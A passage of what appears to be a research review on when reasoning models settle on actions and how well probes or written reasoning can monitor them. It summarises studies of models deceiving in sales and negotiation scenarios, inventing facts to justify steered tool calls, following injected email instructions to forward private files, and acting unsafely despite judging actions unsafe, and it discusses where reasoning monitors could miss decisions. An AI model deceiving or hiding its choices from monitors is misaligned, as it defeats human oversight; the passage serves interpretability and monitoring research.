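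- It predicts which action the model will take.
- Changing it changes the action.
- It is more than a restatement of the prompt.

The third condition needs care because a model computes its states at the end of a prompt from that prompt alone, so in principle the text already determines them. Researchers can compare how well two simple classifiers predict what the model will do, one using the state and the other using only the words. If someone asks about the weather in Paris and the prompt lists a weather tool, the words are enough to predict a tool call, so a probe that also predicts it is little evidence of a decision.

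Sampling also limits how well a probe can predict a decision. Suppose a model calls a tool in 70 of 100 runs on the same prompt. Its states at the end of the prompt are identical in all 100 runs, so a probe on those states gives the same prediction every time and can be right in at most 70. Before it starts to write, the model has at most a tendency to call the tool, and the tokens it samples determine whether it does.

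The token position at which a model makes a decision affects how to monitor it. If the model settles on a harmful action at the end of the prompt, a probe there could flag the action thousands of tokens in advance, and the written reasoning might only justify it. If the model settles on the action while reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt will detect little, and the reasoning is a better place to look.

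### Tool calls that probes predict before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on prompts that contain a user's request and a list of tools. They trained linear probes to predict whether the model would call a tool after reasoning. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth.

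The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end on more than 80% of prompts. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces some uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the position 5% of the way in is usually an arbitrary word mid-sentence, and the model may not copy the information there. Later positions can still read it from the stored states at the end of the prompt, which never change.

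Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and one would probably do well. In their first benchmark, When2Call, some prompts list no tools. The second, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combines one set of simple requests that a tool can handle with another in which no tool fits. A probe could succeed there by detecting which set a prompt came from.

To test for a causal effect, they built a steering vector from the difference between average states just before the reasoning, much as Maar and colleagues did for rhymes. They subtracted it to remove tool calls or added it to create them, at several strengths. They report that 7 to 79% of decisions flipped. The table gives the rates at the greatest strength, with 100 test prompts in each direction.

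| Model and benchmark | Calls removed | Calls added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning turned off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning turned off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so general disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. However, the experiment doesn't show that the decision is made before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the steering vector from a position before the reasoning, but they added it throughout the prompt and at every generated token, including the reasoning. The flips therefore show that this direction affects the decision at some point during the prompt or generation. Steering also worked better with reasoning than without it. That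 would be surprising if the decision were fixed by the end of the prompt, but it makes sense if the vector also acts on hundreds of reasoning tokens.

The same problem affects their conclusion that models rationalise decisions they have already made. In one example, a user asks to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it still notes that the request is about playing music, not volume, but then sets the volume to 100 as if that would play the song. Two other language models classified the steered responses. They agreed on 58 of the calls that steering added in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 53 of those relied on invented facts or assumptions about the user. The model may have been justifying a choice it had already made, but steering could equally have distorted its reasoning first, which then led to the tool call.

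### A choice that appears only at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026) found almost the opposite in *Why2Speak*. They had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Many of the moments for silence came from a different source than the moments for speaking, which could have made probing too easy. Mendi and Bent therefore tested probes within groups of similar conversations and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation.

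Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664 and the text-only classifier 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. By this measure, the decision had barely begun to form three quarters of the way through. The result comes from 196 examples. With so few positions sampled, the rise could have begun anywhere in the last quarter.

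At the same prompt position, a version of the model that answers without reasoning gave a probe score of 0.997, against 0.621 for the text. This comparison is of limited use because that version was apparently fine-tuned to answer directly, so its weights differ too. Its decision is also the next token, so a high score at the last prompt token is as uninformative as Jacopin's supposed planning site.

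The 0.976 at the end of the reasoning has a similar weakness. By then the model has often written its conclusion, and a probe may be picking up those words. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes for a model's final answer did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but reached 0.857 one token before. Probes placed just before the model mentioned some other candidate mostly predicted that candidate rather than the final answer. A different model and task gave the reverse result, so this doesn't explain every late rise. A text-only classifier that also used the reasoning would help show how much of the 0.976 comes from the words.

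*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that a wrong answer was readable before the model wrote it in 10 of 16 runs (63%), compared with 17% on neutral prompts. The study had too few runs to tell whether the commitment grew or was there throughout.

Mendi and Bent also changed the reasoning itself. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Disrupting the reasoning pushes the model towards speaking by default, whatever the removed text contained, so the 27.7% alone doesn't show that the second half matters a lot. The difference between the two conditions is a fairer measure. Keeping the first half of the reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the decisions than filler did.

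The first half therefore influenced decisions that the probe still couldn't predict. Information the model has processed can affect its choice before that information is enough to determine it. So failing to decode a decision at some position is weak evidence that the position has no influence on that decision.

The two studies may disagree mainly because of their tasks. It is often obvious whether a listed tool fits a request, but deciding whether a conversation needs a comment takes judgement. The form of the prompt also makes a difference. Mendi and Bent used shortened, three-line conversations for their main result, but when they used full conversations they found, before the reasoning began, a modest signal beyond the text. There may be no general answer to whether reasoning models decide first and think afterwards.

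### The next move in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's next move could be partly predicted before it reasoned. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards a goal through a maze-like grid written out as text. A small decoder predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's internal states just before the reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from those just after it, compared with 25% by chance.

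For longer sequences, though, the decoder did better from the states before the reasoning than from those after it. From the earlier states, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a longer plan to its immediate action. But the agent receives a new prompt with the updated grid before every move, so these states can affect the fifth move only through the first. The decoder could also have worked out several moves from a map of the grid rather than reading a plan, since the grid largely determines a sensible route. A separate probe recovered a more accurate map before the reasoning (75% of cells correct) than after it (60%). A four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a decoder given only the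 grid's text would be a better test.

They also patched states between pairs of grids with the agent or the goal in different places, so that the best move differed. Replacing the state at one layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, including those at positions where the decoder had predicted it. Replacing the states at all layers did change the action, but according to the main text only at the grid tokens or immediately before the action. An appendix describes the all-layer patches as effective without this restriction. Neither position is informative about an early decision, because replacing every state of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, and the state immediately before an action naturally affects it.

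The next move was partly readable before the reasoning, but there is no evidence that the model's state at that point caused the move. The same was true of the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B. This doesn't rule out a role for the state in choosing the move, since the model can reread the unchanged grid while it reasons.

### Needing a tool and calling it

A probe can also accurately predict something other than the model's choice. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, distinguish between needing a tool and calling one. They count a tool as necessary if the model answers a question wrongly at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters called an unnecessary tool, or failed to call a necessary one, on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8%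 of factual questions.

Linear probes could often detect, near the end of the prompt, both whether a tool was needed and whether the model would call one, although need was harder to detect for factual questions. In the late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues then steered two of the models along the direction for calling a tool in cases where the models had chosen wrongly. This corrected at least 94% of the errors in seven of eight tests and 66% in the other. In most of the errors they traced, the probe for need was right but the model did not act accordingly, which they describe as a gap between knowing and doing.

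"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe could predict the need for a calculator from the length of the expression, even if the model hasn't assessed its own ability. Longer arithmetic expressions are harder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is visible in the form of arithmetic problems, but they don't report a baseline that predicts the need from the text alone. The directions for the need and the call are perpendicular at the last token, but the need could still have influenced the call in earlier layers or at earlier positions, where the directions were sometimes better aligned.

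*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) trained probes on the states of three models while the models judged whether an action was safe. The probes also worked above chance when the models were choosing an action, but the safety judgements did not reliably control what the models did. A monitor that detects whether a model represents an action as dangerous could therefore be accurate and still fail to predict whether the model will take it.

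### When the written reasoning changes

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, intervened on the words instead of the states. Their driving model receives an image and a prompt, writes its reasoning and then gives a navigation command. When they kept the image the same but replaced the reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. It fell to 16.80% when they kept the model's own reasoning and only inverted the direction words. The command evidently follows the direction given in the text. In a second task, where the model plots a path to a target, the mismatched text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

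These results show that the command depends on the text, but not that the model made its choice while writing that text. A model could settle on "left" as soon as it processes the image, write an argument for turning left, and then copy the direction from its argument. Replacing the text would ruin the command in that case too.

Lin and colleagues also trained one model on both reasoning-first and command-first formats. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it gave the command first. The model can therefore choose a command without writing its reasoning first, at least in this task. When it does write the reasoning first, that text strongly influences the command.

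Where a choice began may matter less to a monitor than whether it can affect the action only through the text. If the action reliably follows the written conclusion, a monitor can read that conclusion and know the action before it happens, even if the model made its choice earlier. The dangerous case is a choice that can affect the action without changing the text.

### When deceptive choices become predictable

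Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, located deceptive choices by resampling, much as Bogdan and colleagues did for thought anchors. They placed four reasoning models in five situations where deception pays but no instruction asks for it. For example, a car seller knows of hidden defects, and a job candidate could claim to have a better offer. After sentence $k$ of the reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and recorded the share $\hat p(k)$ that ended in deception. They define a commitment juncture as a sentence that raises this share by more than 0.3:

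$$\hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1) > 0.3 .$$

Between 16.0% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 58.2% (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) of deceptive traces contained such a sentence. On average, the first one came 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining traces, the probability may have risen more gradually or been high from the start.

For each situation, Merrill and Srivastava kept one honest and one deceptive trace from the same prompt. The model's states before the reasoning are identical for both, so no probe on those states could distinguish them. The difference arose while the model was writing. This conclusion applies only to prompts that can lead to either outcome, because the study excluded prompts on which a model always or never deceived.

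Human readers could usually recognise the critical sentence. A majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before that sentence, and in 78.7% when the excerpt included it. Classifiers based on changes in attention transferred between situations better than classifiers based on particular words, which transferred poorly. Patching fewer than 10% of the attention heads also reduced deceptive commitments in situations that were not used to choose the heads. This is causal evidence about which heads matter during the reasoning, but not about any state before the reasoning begins.

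*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about predicting a decision from the reasoning. Automated raters read reasoning that had been cut off just before it revealed the decision. They correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions and 53% of the deceptive ones. The paper describes the result for deception as no better than chance, but random guessing would also misclassify about half of the honest traces. If the raters misclassified only 3% of those, their predictions of deception were strong evidence. Their main weakness was that they missed nearly half of the deceptive traces, even after almost 1,000 words of reasoning.

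Researchers can also ask which action a model would choose if it had to stop reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this after successive sentences and defines commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes. With $\hat a_k$ for the preferred action after prefix $k$,

$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{k : \hat a_{k'} = \hat a_k \ \text{ for all } k' \ge k\}.$$

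Every decision has such a point, even if the preference keeps switching until the last sentence. The measure can also miss the importance of a plan that the model hasn't carried out yet, as Bogdan and colleagues found with forced answers. Of 1,276 decisions by agents, only 753 had a sentence in the reasoning that clearly settled on the eventual action, with no different action mentioned afterwards. A monitor that relies on a clear statement of intent would find none in the other 41%.

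### Exposure to an attack and compliance with it

Baselines matter most when the prompt contains something suspicious. For example, an agent may read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions, such as to forward private files. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes exposure, in which the agent receives such instructions, from commitment, in which it goes on to follow them. A monitor that only detects exposure will raise an alarm even when the agent ignores the attack.

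Sinha used runs of Qwen2.5-7B as an agent in a simulated workplace. The agent was attacked and made an unsafe tool call in 141 runs, was attacked but stayed safe in 99, and was not attacked in 40. A probe trained to separate the unsafe runs from all others mostly detected whether the agent had been attacked. It perfectly separated safe runs with an attack from runs without one (AUROC 1.000), but among the attacked runs it predicted the unsafe call from earlier steps with an AUROC of only 0.672.

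Training only on attacked runs raised this to 0.853, up to two steps before the call. Part of the gain came from switching to a better type of probe, since the original type reached only 0.763 with the new training data. But a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs in the visible text scored 0.855. When Sinha tested on user tasks absent from training, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780. So the unsafe call is predictable, but there is no sign that the model's states predict it better than the text does.

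The states may still contain more than a restatement of the text. Both classifiers might be detecting how persuasive each attack is, and the model could also represent its decision. But for this kind of attack, a monitor that reads the text would do about as well as one that reads the states. Sinha sees more use for probes when the text is unavailable or has been cleaned up.

Sinha also suggests that the choice of training examples may explain some contradictory results. In a 2026 study, Fomin and colleagues found a direction that perfectly separated constructed examples but detected none of 143 contexts in which the model then acted unsafely. A probe trained to distinguish situations can easily fail this way when it is used to predict what the model does within a single situation.

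### An experiment that could locate the decision

None of these studies combines a text-only baseline with an intervention confined to one position before the reasoning. An experiment on tool calls could do both. It would start with pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words but lead to different actions. For example, if a tool that finds hair salons requires a city, the model would call it for "Find a salon in Pleasanton" but ask for the city after "Find a salon near me". Running each prompt many times would show whether the model's choice is consistent enough that it could have been made before the reasoning.

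The researchers would then train a probe on the states at the last prompt token and a text classifier on the prompts, and test both on tools that were not in the training data. The pairs should vary in what makes the call possible, so that no particular word reveals the answer. If the probe did clearly better than the text classifier, the state would meet the first and third conditions.

To test the second, they would take the model's reasoning about Pleasanton and cut it off before it states a conclusion. They would keep those words, replace the states at the last prompt token with those from the other prompt, in every layer, and let the model choose an action. They would then repeat the patch but let the model write new reasoning. Comparing the two versions separates influence through the stored states from influence through the words:

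| Action changes with the reasoning kept | Action changes with new reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The early state affects the action without needing to change the words |
| No | Yes | The early state affects the action by changing the reasoning |
| Yes | No | The early state can affect the action, but new reasoning corrects the change |
| No | No | The model decides later, or works out the choice again from the prompt |

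The first row would be the most worrying for anyone who monitors written reasoning, because the same text could precede different actions. In the second row, the decision would exist before the model starts to write, but a monitor could still detect it in the text.

As a control, the researchers would need to patch in states from a prompt that leads to the same action. This should change nothing, as Arghal and colleagues found in all 144 of their control runs. The researchers should also patch in both directions, since either the early state or the prompt's other tokens might be enough to produce the original action. If the reasoning already mentions Pleasanton, those words may outweigh the patched state, so a failure to change the action would be weaker evidence than a success. Repeating the patch after each sentence of the reasoning would show where the model's stored states begin to determine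 its action.
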